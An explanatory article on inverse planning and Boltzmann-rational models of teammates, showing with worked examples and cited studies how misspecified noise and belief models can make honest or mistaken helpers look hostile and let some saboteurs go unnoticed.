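# How misspecified models of rationality make honest mistakes look hostile

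## How an observer infers whether a teammate is helping or hindering

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Psychologists who study how people do this and computer scientists who build systems that try to do it use much of the same mathematics. Inference is harder in teams because an agent's goal can be about someone else. A teammate may want its partner to succeed, want its partner to fail, or not care.

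Two cooks share a small kitchen and a single pot. On three orders in a row, the first cook brings onions to the pot, the second is standing in front of it and doesn't move, and the order goes out late. The second cook may want the orders to fail, she may believe that the soup needs another minute and nobody should touch it, or she may think only one move ahead and not notice that she is about to be in the way. The first cook would see the same behavior in each case.

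The first cook is the *observer*, though a manager or monitoring software could also fill that role. A *hostile teammate*, or saboteur, aims to make the team or its partner less successful. A *clumsy teammate* wants the team to succeed but acts badly through error, ignorance or poor planning. To tell them apart by what they do, the observer needs a theory of how each would behave, and the theory of the clumsy teammate is harder to develop.

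### Planning, and planning run backwards

The theory starts with an agent choosing what to do. A *state* is a full description of the situation, including where each cook stands and what is in the pot. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as stepping left or staying put, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. A *reward function* assigns a number to how much the agent likes each outcome or action, with effort lowering that number. A discount factor, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process and use it to compute the *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Planning means computing these values and choosing actions that score high.

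*Inverse planning* runs this backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set it out as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the observer found each goal before watching. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent were pursuing that goal. Multiplying the two for every candidate goal and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, which is how plausible the observer should now find each goal.

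Nearly all the difficulty sits in the likelihood, because the observer must assume something about how goals produce actions. Perfect planning won't do. A perfect planner never makes a slip, so a single slip would drive the probability of the true goal to zero for good. The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value):

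P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′

In this model, an agent is more likely to choose better actions but might choose any action. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the agent picks the better one. When β is zero, the choice is completely random, and as β approaches infinity, the agent always chooses the optimal action (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

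Suppose that in the kitchen, stepping aside is worth one point more than staying put to a cook who wants to help, and one point less to a cook who wants to hinder. With β = 2, a helper stays put about 12% of the time and a hinderer about 88%. An observer who began at even odds and saw the cook stay put once should then be 88% confident that she is hindering. With β = 0.5, the same observation would justify only 62% confidence, and with β = 5, more than 99%. So β describes how reliable the teammate is and also determines how much the observer infers from each action.

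*LESS is More* (2020) derives the Boltzmann formula from a choice axiom by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, with the added assumption that an option's desirability grows exponentially with its reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and proves that it follows from a short list of axioms. The central axiom requires the relative odds of two actions to depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other actions are available. Luce set out to model people, but Pitis uses the axioms to prescribe how an agent should choose, so the theorem is not evidence that a confused cook makes her mistakes in this pattern.

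*Reward inference*, also called inverse reinforcement learning, means estimating an agent's reward function from its behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most reward inference algorithms assume that the agent is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal in a related sense called maximum causal entropy. The paper describes Boltzmann rationality as a form of "noisy optimality".

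The basic model also represents incompetence only as noise. Baker and colleagues open with a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs the other way. Their simplest model assumes she has one fixed goal, so it can explain her reversal only as erratic pursuit of that goal, with a low β. In their richer models, she can change her mind or run an errand on the way. She can't be wrong about where things are in any of these models, because they all assume that the agent sees the whole environment and has accurate beliefs about it. Baker and colleagues sketched a version that represents beliefs separately, but left its implementation for later.

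### *Help or Hinder*, step by step

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to goals about other agents. Their world is a small maze seen from above, containing a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. Two agents move around in it. Small wants to reach either the flower or the tree, and about 40% of its moves fail. Large can push both Small and the boulder, and its moves never fail. Large may want the flower or the tree for itself, or it may have a social goal, in which case its reward is

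R(Large) = ρ × expected R(Small) − cost of Large's action

The *care weight* ρ is how much Large values Small's success relative to its own effort. Large is a helper if ρ is positive and a hinderer if ρ is negative. Pushing, blocking and making way result from Large's planning and are not written into the formula. With the same positive ρ, Large shoves Small towards the flower in one layout, clears a boulder in another, and moves aside in a third.

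The computation starts with Small, which plans as if Large moves more or less at random, with a preference for low-penalty actions. Large then uses a model of Small's planning to predict what Small will do, and works out its own action values under each goal it might have. The reasoning stops at these two levels. Moving carries a penalty of 1 and staying still a penalty of 0.1, which discourages Large from moving without a reason. The Boltzmann formula with β = 2 converts the action values into action probabilities. Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule to everything both agents have done, starting from equal odds on each goal and averaging over a range of strengths for ρ and for the pull of the flower and the tree.

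In one scenario, Large moves over both objects, so at first it could want either of them or have a goal involving Small. Then it steps off the object it has reached and into Small's path. An agent that wanted the object would have no reason to leave it, so the posterior shifts sharply towards hindering. The human subjects' judgments shifted the same way.

Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, each shown in full and also cut off at three points, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip they chose one of four goals for Large (flower, tree, help, hinder) and rated their confidence. Ullman and colleagues compared the average judgements with their model and with a rival model without planning. The rival used ten visual cues, such as Large's distance from Small and how that distance was changing, with weights fitted to the subjects' answers.

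| Correlation with human judgements | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals together | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Telling helping from hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Inverse planning's overall correlation of 0.83 is only modestly higher than the cue model's 0.77, and the cue model did better for the flower and the tree. Inverse planning has a clearer advantage in inferring the sign of ρ, which determines whether Large is helping or hindering. For many clips in which people were sure that Large was helping, or sure that it was hindering, the cue model gave the two roughly equal odds. The cue model also generalized poorly, and its correlation fell to 0.42 when it was fitted on scenarios without a moving boulder and tested on scenarios with one. On the full-length videos, the planning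 model and the subjects favoured the same goal in 23 of 24 cases.

These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, and people can be wrong about a teammate. The study shows that inverse planning is a good model of those judgments in this maze. The design almost entirely excluded clumsy helpers. "We assume agents have access to the true environment dynamics", Ullman and colleagues write, and they call this a simplification of a more realistic framework in which agents have partial or false knowledge. They also told subjects that the agents knew the position of every goal, agent and obstacle. Large never fumbled a move, and none of the four answer options let subjects report that it meant well but made a mistake.

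### The same assumption since 2009

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, rebuilt the model to generate short animations, with a robot in the role of Large and a cube of cheese in the role of Small. They note that the original had been applied only to hand-designed stories about rational agents. Because their software also had to evaluate senseless behaviour, they added the hypothesis that a character is irrational, meaning that it chooses actions uniformly at random. This hypothesis describes only one kind of clumsy teammate, whose mistakes have no pattern.

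They also found that competent help often doesn't look like help. When a helpful robot simply followed its best plan from a random starting position, an average of 6% of viewers said it was helping. When the software instead chose the robot's moves to make its attitude obvious, the average was 73%. For hindering robots, the corresponding figures were 29% and 62%. Many of the plain animations contained little interaction between the characters, so viewers could reasonably guess that the robot was indifferent. Still, an observer who relies on obvious signs of help may take a long time to recognize a good teammate.

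A more recent descendant, described in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026), simulates the physics of a scene and infers each agent's strength along with its goal and its attitude to the other agent. It can therefore, in principle, attribute a failed push to weakness, the one honest reason for failure it allows for. On 100 test videos, its judgements of whether two agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial correlated at 0.78 with those of 200 people. It did worst when the agents wanted to move the same object to different places, identifying their goals 59% of the time against 76% for people, and it often mistook such a rival for an agent trying to obstruct the other. In one video, an agent steals a ball to take it somewhere else, and the model gave substantial weight to the possibility that the thief was trying to thwart the owner. It did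 so because spite explained the movements about as well as the thief's real goal, not because either agent was confused or inept.

In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write that inverse planning remains a standard model of how people infer each other's mental states. They add that standard tests either give the model a predefined list of actions or put the agent in a grid world, where the experimenter sets the costs of acting and assumes that everyone knows them.

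The closest current work to *Help or Hinder* comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) give each agent a private reward plus an altruism weight λ on the average private reward of the others. This λ is equivalent to the care weight, and is negative for adversarial agents, zero for selfish ones and positive for altruists. They prove that watching an agent with one set of partners generally leaves its private reward ambiguous, but that an observer can recover λ exactly after seeing every agent in two groups that behave differently enough. The proof assumes that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, meaning each is Boltzmann-rational given what the others do.

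They then offer two methods for estimating λ from data. The simpler one assumes that agents are Boltzmann rational, while the main one assumes only that they are close to optimal. However, the best-performing version of the main method still relies on the Boltzmann formula, because it measures closeness by how far an agent's behaviour diverges from the Boltzmann response to its partners. On random three-player games, the main method's error in λ was 0.024 and the simpler one's was 0.040, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. An existing method, which used data from only one group, scored 0.855.

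Villin and Dimitrakakis also ran a test in a simulated kitchen, where three mildly antisocial chefs worked two to a shift. Passing ingredients counted as cooperation and blocking the pot as an adversarial act. The error was 0.008, rising to 0.076 when the method had data from only one pair of chefs. These errors are small, but the simulated agents in all these tests made Boltzmann mistakes, the kind the methods are designed for, and knew one another's private rewards. The model does not cover a chef who blocks the pot because she has misunderstood what her colleague wants. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures of suboptimality capture human irrationality.

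### Two ways to be wrong

In the games studied in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), a player can pay 1 to give a partner 3, or keep the money. When a player keeps it, the partner has three possible explanations. The player may be selfish, may be an altruist who made a mistake, or may be willing to cooperate but believe the partner is selfish. The paper models mistakes as random actions that a player takes with some fixed probability, however large the resulting loss. Under the Boltzmann formula, by contrast, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss grows, so an observer who relies on it will find a very damaging mistake much harder to forgive than a trivial one.

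An observer can misjudge the cause of a teammate's bad action in two ways. Mistaking a clumsy teammate for a hostile one is a *false accusation*, and mistaking a hostile teammate for a clumsy one is a *missed saboteur*.

Chandra and colleagues wanted to create dramatic irony with a scene in which a robot tries to help the cheese but is wrong about where the cheese wants to go. They searched for an animation that would make their simulated viewer confident of the cheese's true goal and, given that goal, confident that the robot was hindering. In the resulting animation, the robot keeps pushing the cheese off the tile it wants. The human audience is supposed to understand that the robot means well, but the simulated viewer concludes that it is hostile because the viewer's model cannot represent a robot with a false belief.

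An observer can also miss a real saboteur. In the kitchen example, an observer who assumes β = 2 expects a well-meaning cook to block the pot about 12% of the time, so a hostile cook who blocks it no more often than that will not stand out. Lowering β to 0.5 protects honest cooks from hasty accusation, but it raises the expected rate of innocent blocking to 38%, and a saboteur can then block the pot that often without standing out. If mistakes are random, the choice of β is therefore a trade-off between false accusations and missed saboteurs. But a cook who wrongly believes that the soup needs another minute will block the pot every time, so her mistakes are not random.

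## How the Boltzmann noise model turns repeated mistakes into evidence of hostility

The Boltzmann formula poorly describes the cook who is wrong about the soup, partly because it makes errors that lose many points so rare. With β = 2, a helper has a 12% chance of making an error that loses 1 point, a 1.8% chance of making one that loses 2, and a 0.25% chance of making one that loses 3. The formula also treats each error as an independent draw, so it ignores the cook's habits.

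Under the Boltzmann model, a person's past choices carry no information about her next one once her goal and current situation are known. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days running. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model and knows that she wants to get to the office still predicts route B for day five, with high confidence. Real people repeat themselves, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited time to think. Laidlaw and Dragan found examples of this in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players run a kitchen together. In examples from all three kitchen layouts, a player came back to the same position several times in one session and made the same poor move each time. A Boltzmann model that was given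 the players' goal predicted their moves no better than random guessing.

The commuter's goal is known and fixed, so the observer learns nothing from the four days. But when the observer is trying to work out the goal, any persistent pattern in the agent's behaviour counts as evidence about what she wants, because the model draws new noise at every step and the goal is the only thing about her that lasts. A cook who blocks the pot once may have slipped, but if she blocks it four times, the most likely explanation under the model is that she wants it blocked.

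### Four mistakes in a row

An invented example shows how quickly repeated mistakes can look hostile. At each step, a teammate chooses action A or action B, and A is worth 1 point more to the team. The observer assumes the teammate is either a helper, who values A 1 point more than B, or a hinderer, who values B 1 point more than A. The observer also assumes β = 2 and initially puts the chance that the teammate is a hinderer at 1%.

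The stakes and β are the same as in the kitchen example, so a helper picks B 11.9% of the time and a hinderer 88.1%. Each B therefore multiplies the odds of hostility by the ratio of these probabilities, e² (about 7.4), and each A divides the odds by the same factor.

| Bs in a row | Probability of hostility, β = 2 | Probability of hostility, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7% | 1.6% |
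| 2 | 36% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 80% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 97% | 7% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 60% |

At β = 2, an observer who starts with a 1 in 100 prior on hostility will find it the more likely explanation after three mistakes. A lower prior doesn't help much. If she starts at 1 in 10,000, it takes five mistakes.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of hostility, because each action then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If the stakes vary from step to step, and the hinderer's values are always the helper's with the sign reversed, the observer's conclusion reduces to a running total:

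log-odds of hostility = log prior odds + β × (stakes of the steps where the teammate chose the worse action − stakes of the steps where she chose the better one)

The observer in effect measures malice by adding up the net damage and multiplying it by β. One error that does 3 points of damage counts exactly as much as three errors that do 1 point each. The total does not show whether the errors were alike, even though someone with a mistaken belief would be expected to repeat the same error in the same situation.

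*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) analyses a test with the same feature. In a social dilemma, where defecting benefits the individual but hurts the pair, an observer must decide whether an opponent is fully cooperative or fully hostile. Noise sometimes changes a player's intended action. The noise in each round is independent of earlier rounds, so the observer counts defections over a window of rounds and forgives them up to a threshold. The paper then adds opponents who intend to cooperate in some rounds and defect in others. These additions never raise the threshold, and in the settings studied they lower it by at most one defection. They can't make the observer more lenient because they only add partly hostile explanations that compete with the honest one for the same evidence. To become more lenient, she would need to consider another honest explanation, such as a helper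 with a false belief.

A mistake counts as stronger evidence of hostility when the observer assumes a higher β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that whenever a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of that person's true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With β = 5 in the two-action example, a single B multiplies the odds of hostility by 148 and raises the observer's estimate of its probability from 1% to 60%. With β = 0.5, it takes ten Bs in a row to get past 50%.

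An observer who assumes a low β is also slower to detect real saboteurs. Suppose a saboteur acts with β = 2 and so picks B 88% of the time. If the observer also assumes β = 2, the log-odds of sabotage rise by an average of 1.52 per step, and the observer moves from the 1% prior to even odds in about 3 steps. If the observer assumes β = 0.5, the log-odds rise by only 0.38 per step, and reaching even odds takes about 12 steps.

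Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. They prove that if a person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of the data whatever β the observer assumes, so a low value does little harm with a competent demonstrator. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a slight underestimate did better than an overestimate in its gridworld tests. Erring low is good advice for a robot learning from someone who is trying to teach it, but both studies measure how well a learner recovers a demonstrator's reward function, and neither measures the harm from nine extra steps of sabotage.

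### Why more evidence can make the observer surer of the wrong answer

One might hope that an observer who watches for long enough will eventually get it right. To see when that is true, let q(a) be how often the teammate really takes action a, and let p_help(a) and p_hind(a) be how often the observer expects a helper and a hinderer to take it. Each action adds log[p_hind(a)/p_help(a)] to the log-odds of hostility. Averaged over what the teammate really does, the change per step is

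drift = Σ q(a) · log[p_hind(a)/p_help(a)]

Dividing q(a) by each of the two predictions splits this sum into two parts:

drift = Σ q(a) · log[q(a)/p_help(a)] − Σ q(a) · log[q(a)/p_hind(a)] = KL(q ‖ p_help) − KL(q ‖ p_hind)

KL(q ‖ p), the *KL divergence*, measures how badly the distribution p predicts data drawn from q, and is zero when the prediction is exact. If the helper model predicts the teammate's behaviour worse than the hinderer model does, the drift is positive and the log-odds of hostility rise roughly in proportion to the number of actions observed. The teammate's actual goal affects the drift only through what she does.

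A clumsy teammate wants the team to succeed, but a bad habit leads her to pick B 70% of the time. With β = 2, the observer expects a helper to pick B 12% of the time and a hinderer 88%. Both predictions are wrong, but the hinderer model is closer. Its KL divergence from her actual behavior is 0.12, compared with 0.92 for the helper model, so the log odds of hostility rise by an average of 0.8 per action. After 20 actions, 14 of them Bs, the observer puts the odds of hostility at about 90,000 to 1.

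The observer is this confident because both explanations fit badly but one fits much worse. A hinderer of the assumed kind would pick B 14 times or fewer in 20 only about 2.5% of the time, so an observer who checked the hinderer hypothesis on its own would have some reason to suspect that neither explanation fits. Bayes' rule doesn't include that check, and it makes the probabilities of the listed hypotheses sum to 1 even if none of them is true.

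*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the values the prior allows and the true distribution of the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the analysis to models with infinitely many parameters and proved that the posterior concentrates near the allowed values with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. An observer therefore converges on the truth if it is among the allowed values, and otherwise on the closest alternative. If a teammate is clumsy and the model can't represent that, the closest alternative may be that the teammate is a saboteur.

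*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review, notes that a prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't repair a misspecified model. The review also notes that the posterior's stated uncertainty becomes unreliable, so intervals that should contain the answer 95% of the time in repeated use no longer do. An observer who reports 97% confidence that a teammate is hostile is therefore comparing her hypotheses with each other, and such reports needn't be right 97% of the time.

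The posterior may also never settle. Berk found that the asymptotic carrier can contain more than one value, and gave an example in which the posterior doesn't converge. The same thing happens in the two-action example if the teammate is so confused that she picks A and B equally often. The helper and hinderer models then fit equally badly, so the log-odds have no drift and move up or down by 2 at each step. The observer still usually becomes confident, but luck determines which way. After 100 actions, there is a 38% chance that the observer is at least 96% sure of hostility and a 54% chance that she is at least 99% sure of good will. She is in real doubt in only the remaining 8% of cases.

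A common statistical remedy is to give each observation less weight relative to the prior. In the version Jewson describes, the analyst does this by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1. In the two-action example, this multiplies every change in the log-odds by w, and setting w to a quarter exactly reproduces the β = 0.5 column of the table. The observer takes longer to accuse anyone, but multiplying the drift by a positive number can't change its sign, so the observer still eventually concludes that a clumsy teammate with a bad habit is hostile.

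### Careless teammates and mistaken ones

In the basic two-action example, the drift simplifies to β × (2q − 1), where q is now the fraction of the time the teammate picks B. The direction in which the observer's opinion moves depends on whether the teammate picks B more than half the time, and the assumed β affects only how fast it moves.

A careless helper whose true β is 0.5 picks B 38% of the time, while an observer who assumes β = 2 expects 12%. Because 38% is less than half, his log-odds that she is hostile fall by an average of 0.49 per step, and he will come to trust her. He may wrongly suspect her before then. There is a 5.4% chance that she picks B on her first three turns, which would make him 80% sure that she is hostile. The chance that his suspicion ever passes 50% is 22%, compared with 0.25% for a helper whose true β is 2.

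These alarms pass only if the observer keeps watching and the teammate keeps working. If the first cook has the second sent home as soon as hostility looks more likely than not, the second cook never gets to show the run of good behaviour that would have cleared her. A fair method of inference can still do lasting harm to careless people if someone acts on its estimate when that estimate is most wrong.

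The mistaken teammate is in a much worse position. Suppose she wants the team to succeed, wrongly believes that B is better by 1 point, and acts on that belief with β = 2. She will pick B 88% of the time. Her behaviour matches the hinderer model exactly, so the drift is the full 1.52 per step and no positive value of β will reverse it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns more generally that if a systematic bias makes an agent repeatedly fail to choose what it prefers, an observer who treats errors as unstructured noise may conclude that the agent doesn't prefer it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can give worse conclusions than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

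The threshold of one half also lets a patient saboteur escape suspicion. If she picks B 45% of the time, she does nearly four times as much damage as the observer expects from a helper, but the drift is still −0.2 per step, so he trusts her more the longer he watches.

The reassuring result about careless helpers depends on the hinderer being the exact opposite of the helper. Suppose the observer instead considers a mild hinderer, who values B only 0.1 points above A. With β = 2, such a hinderer would pick B 55% of the time. The careless helper picks B 38% of the time, which the mild hinderer now explains better than the fully committed, fairly reliable helper does. The drift becomes +0.16 per step, so on average the observer passes even odds after about 29 actions and keeps moving toward the hinderer hypothesis. A wrong β can therefore produce a permanent false accusation without any systematic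 bias if the observer's list of hypotheses is lopsided, as it is here, with someone mildly against the team but nobody mildly in favour of it.

### Carelessness and half-heartedness look the same

The careless helper's choices would have perfectly fitted the hypothesis of a mildly favourable teammate. Someone who values A only 0.25 points above B and acts with β = 2 picks B 38% of the time, exactly as often as someone who values A 1 point above B and acts with β = 0.5. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, which is 0.5 in both cases, so more observations of this choice cannot show whether the teammate is careless or only mildly favourable.

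The same ambiguity turns up wherever people use the formula. *Choice with multiple alternatives*, by Bierlaire, explains that in the logit model, as economists call it, analysts can estimate only the products of the scale parameter and the coefficients, so they usually set the scale to 1. Bierlaire adds that the scale still exists even though it can't be estimated from the data, and that this is important to remember when applying the model in a specific context. With the scale fixed, a cook who makes more mistakes under pressure may seem to care less about the orders on a busy night than on a quiet one, even though only her error rate has changed. Pitis calls any claim about the right amount of randomness "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". In the two-action example, "β = 2" is meaningful only because the example also stipulates that A is worth 1 point more.

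In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study two-player zero-sum games, where an observer can't tell a highly rational player with low stakes from a highly irrational one with high stakes. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the overall size of the reward function is known. They show that if the assumed size is twice the true one, the estimated randomness is also twice its true value, but the relative importance of the reward features is still correct.

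Rescaling a reward function by a positive number can make someone's good will look larger or smaller, but it can't turn good will into ill will. *Help or Hinder* averaged over a range of strengths for the care weight ρ, so an observer who does the same considers weak helpers as well as weak hinderers. She can therefore explain the careless cook as a weak helper instead of a weak hinderer. That is unfair to a cook who cares a great deal and is bad at her job, but much less unfair than calling her hostile. The approach fails only when behavior is completely random. Virk and colleagues prove that their method can't identify the reward function in that case, and a cook who acts this way looks the same whether she is devoted, indifferent or hostile.

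This ambiguity biases the reward estimates of an observer who has β wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner who chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, and who normally knows how random the expert is. An appendix considers a learner who has the wrong β. The expert then behaves exactly like one who has the assumed β but whose reward function is multiplied by the true β divided by the assumed β. For the careless helper, this factor is 0.5/2, or a quarter. The learner recovers the rescaled reward function accurately, and more demonstrations do not remove the bias.

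The appendix also covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, but Villin and colleagues require that some reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour. This is a reasonable condition for a careless or slightly confused expert. But the cook who is wrong about the soup behaves as if her reward function had the opposite sign, so she falls outside the guarantee unless the stakes are tiny.

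### Counting the ways to step aside

Another weakness of the Boltzmann formula is that how much each mistake counts depends on the list of available actions. *LESS is More* gives the standard example. If there are two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If two more paths are added on the right, nearly identical to the one already there, the probability of going left falls to a quarter, although the left path has not changed.

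The study tested this on 80 people recruited online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left path and a right path of equal length, with a plainly worse third path included to catch people who weren't reading the instructions. This group went left 47.5% of the time. Another group saw the same layout with two extra paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. People apparently treated the three paths on the right almost as a single option. The gap was statistically significant, although the test involved one simple choice on a small grid and the second group had only 37 people.

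Suppose the second cook can now clear the pot in three equally good ways, by moving left, right or back, but can still block it in only one. An observer with β = 2 now expects a helper to block the pot 4.3% of the time instead of 11.9%. Each block multiplies the odds of hostility by 16.5 instead of 7.4, and each time she steps aside the odds fall by a factor of only 3.3. Two blocks in a row raise the observer's probability that she is hostile from 1% to 73%, compared with 36% before.

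If the cook chose by the Boltzmann formula, having more ways to step aside would make her block less often, and the observer would be right to adjust. But if she first decides whether to move and only then where to go, as the people in the experiment roughly seem to have done, the extra options don't change how often she blocks. With one way to step aside, the observer would eventually have trusted the careless helper who blocks 38% of the time. Now she has a drift of +0.31 per step, and after about 15 actions the observer will on average think her more likely hostile than not, and he won't change his mind. Conversely, if there are three ways to block and one way to step aside, a careless saboteur who blocks 62% of the time will gradually earn the observer's trust.

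The observer's suspicion depends on the number of available actions, which is often an arbitrary result of how someone wrote the model. A programmer who lets the cooks move in eight directions instead of four also changes how suspicious the observer will be of a cook who stands still, probably without meaning to. *LESS is More* describes the general pattern, in which a Boltzmann observer infers too much from behaviour that has few similar alternatives and too little from behaviour that has many.

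The remedies group similar options together. Pitis points to the nested logit model, in which the analyst sorts actions into groups in advance. The alternative in *LESS is More* reduces the weight of each option according to how many others resemble it. It predicted 47.5% in the experiment, which was not significantly different from the observed 41%. However, Boltzmann inference recovered preferences more accurately when simulated people chose by the Boltzmann formula. When the researchers pooled demonstrations from 12 people teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee mug, the new method's conclusions depended more heavily than Boltzmann's on which alternative movements the computer happened to sample. Someone also has to supply the new method with a list of the features that make two actions similar.

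Grouping the options would help the careless cook, whose rate of blocking lies between the rates the observer expects from a helper and a hinderer. It would not help the cook who is wrong about the soup, because she blocks the pot on every order, however the observer counts her alternatives.

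## Teammates who act on false beliefs

A cook wrongly believes that the soup needs another minute. She wants the orders to go out, so she decides to stand in front of the pot until the minute is up. If she were right about the soup, her colleague would have reason to thank her. Her planning is sound, but there is an error in her *world model*, which is her beliefs about the state of the kitchen and what her actions will do.

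Every planner computes action values from its own world model, because it has no other. Write T̂(s′ | s, a) for the probability the cook gives to ending up in state s′ if she takes action a in state s. Her action values are then

Q̂(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V̂(s′)], with the sum running over next states s′

Here R is her reward function, γ is the discount factor, and V̂(s′) is what she expects to gain from s′ onwards. She then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with Q̂ in place of Q. If she is unsure what state she is in, she averages over the states she thinks possible. The observer described so far uses the same formulas, but with the true probabilities instead of hers. He therefore works out what a helper would do if she knew the soup was cooked, when she actually believes it is still raw.

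A false belief persists, unlike random noise, so a teammate who holds one makes the same error whenever the same situation comes up. She also works around anything that would prevent the error. If her colleague reaches past her with the onions, she shifts to stay in front of him, just as someone guarding the pot out of spite would. How often she errs depends on the stakes she imagines. Suppose, in the two-action example, that she believes B is 1 point better when it is really 3 points worse. With β = 2, she picks B 88% of the time. The observer expects a helper to pick B only 0.25% of the time, so seeing her do it once raises his probability that she is hostile from 1% to 80%.

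### Wrong about the kitchen, the controls or the colleague

A cook who thinks the storeroom is locked will take a longer route to fetch onions, and an observer who knows it is unlocked will think she is stalling. Her false belief is about the state of the world, and it usually ends when she tries the door. An observer can often tell whether she has had the chance to try it.

False beliefs about the effects of actions are harder to correct. If a teammate cooking soup thinks that turning the dial to the right lowers the heat, she will turn it further right when the soup starts to smoke, and burn the soup while trying to save it. Seeing the smoke isn't enough to correct her belief, because she also has to realize that she is causing it.

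A teammate may also be wrong about what her partner wants. A real helper has to apply the care weight ρ from *Help or Hinder* to her own estimate of her partner's reward. If that estimate has the wrong sign, a positive ρ produces the same actions as a negative ρ with a correct estimate. In the animation by Chandra and colleagues, the robot that keeps pushing the cheese off the tile it wants is this kind of helper.

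### Recovering beliefs about what actions do

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) introduced a general method for inferring from a person's behaviour what she believes about dynamics, meaning the effects of her actions. Golub and colleagues had already done this in a narrower setting, for people controlling a brain-machine interface with linear dynamics, as had Rafferty and colleagues for students whose misconceptions came from a fixed list.

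A program can learn what actions really do from records of what happened after each one, but it can infer what a person expected to happen only from what she chose. Ordinary reward inference solves for the reward function given known dynamics. Reddy and colleagues reverse this by assuming the reward function is known and solving for the dynamics she has in mind.

The method starts with recordings of a person's actions on several tasks whose goals are known. A program keeps a separate set of action values for each task and a single internal dynamics model for all of them, which represents her beliefs about what her actions do. It adjusts both to make her recorded actions as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula, and it penalizes action values that don't follow from the internal dynamics and the task's reward. With only one task, the program can settle on an internal model in which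 every action leads to the best possible next state. Using several tasks rules this out, because the same beliefs must account for her behaviour on all of them. The program can also assume that she expects only results that some available action could really produce, as if she had mixed up the buttons.

An assistant can use the learned model to infer from the button she pressed where she expected to go, then take the action that actually leads there. A reward inference algorithm can also use the dynamics she believes in, instead of the true ones, when it tries to learn an unknown goal.

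In the first two of its three simulations, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* tests a program that infers how users think their controls work. In the first, users tried to reach a target on a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled controls, so "left" might move them down. The program recovered their beliefs accurately when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but did worse when it varied from place to place. In the second, a user steered a sliding object as if it had no inertia, and kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The program correctly inferred that she assumed there was no inertia and thought the arrow keys set the object's speed, when they set its acceleration.

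The third simulation matters most for judging teammates. The simulated users had scrambled beliefs about the controls but moved near-optimally given those beliefs. A standard reward inference algorithm that assumed they knew the controls failed to learn what they wanted. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards once it had the users' internal dynamics, meaning their beliefs about how the controls worked. Reddy and colleagues also tried an algorithm that learned the rewards and internal dynamics at the same time, without using any tasks whose goals were known. It beat a random policy but did much worse than their two-stage method.

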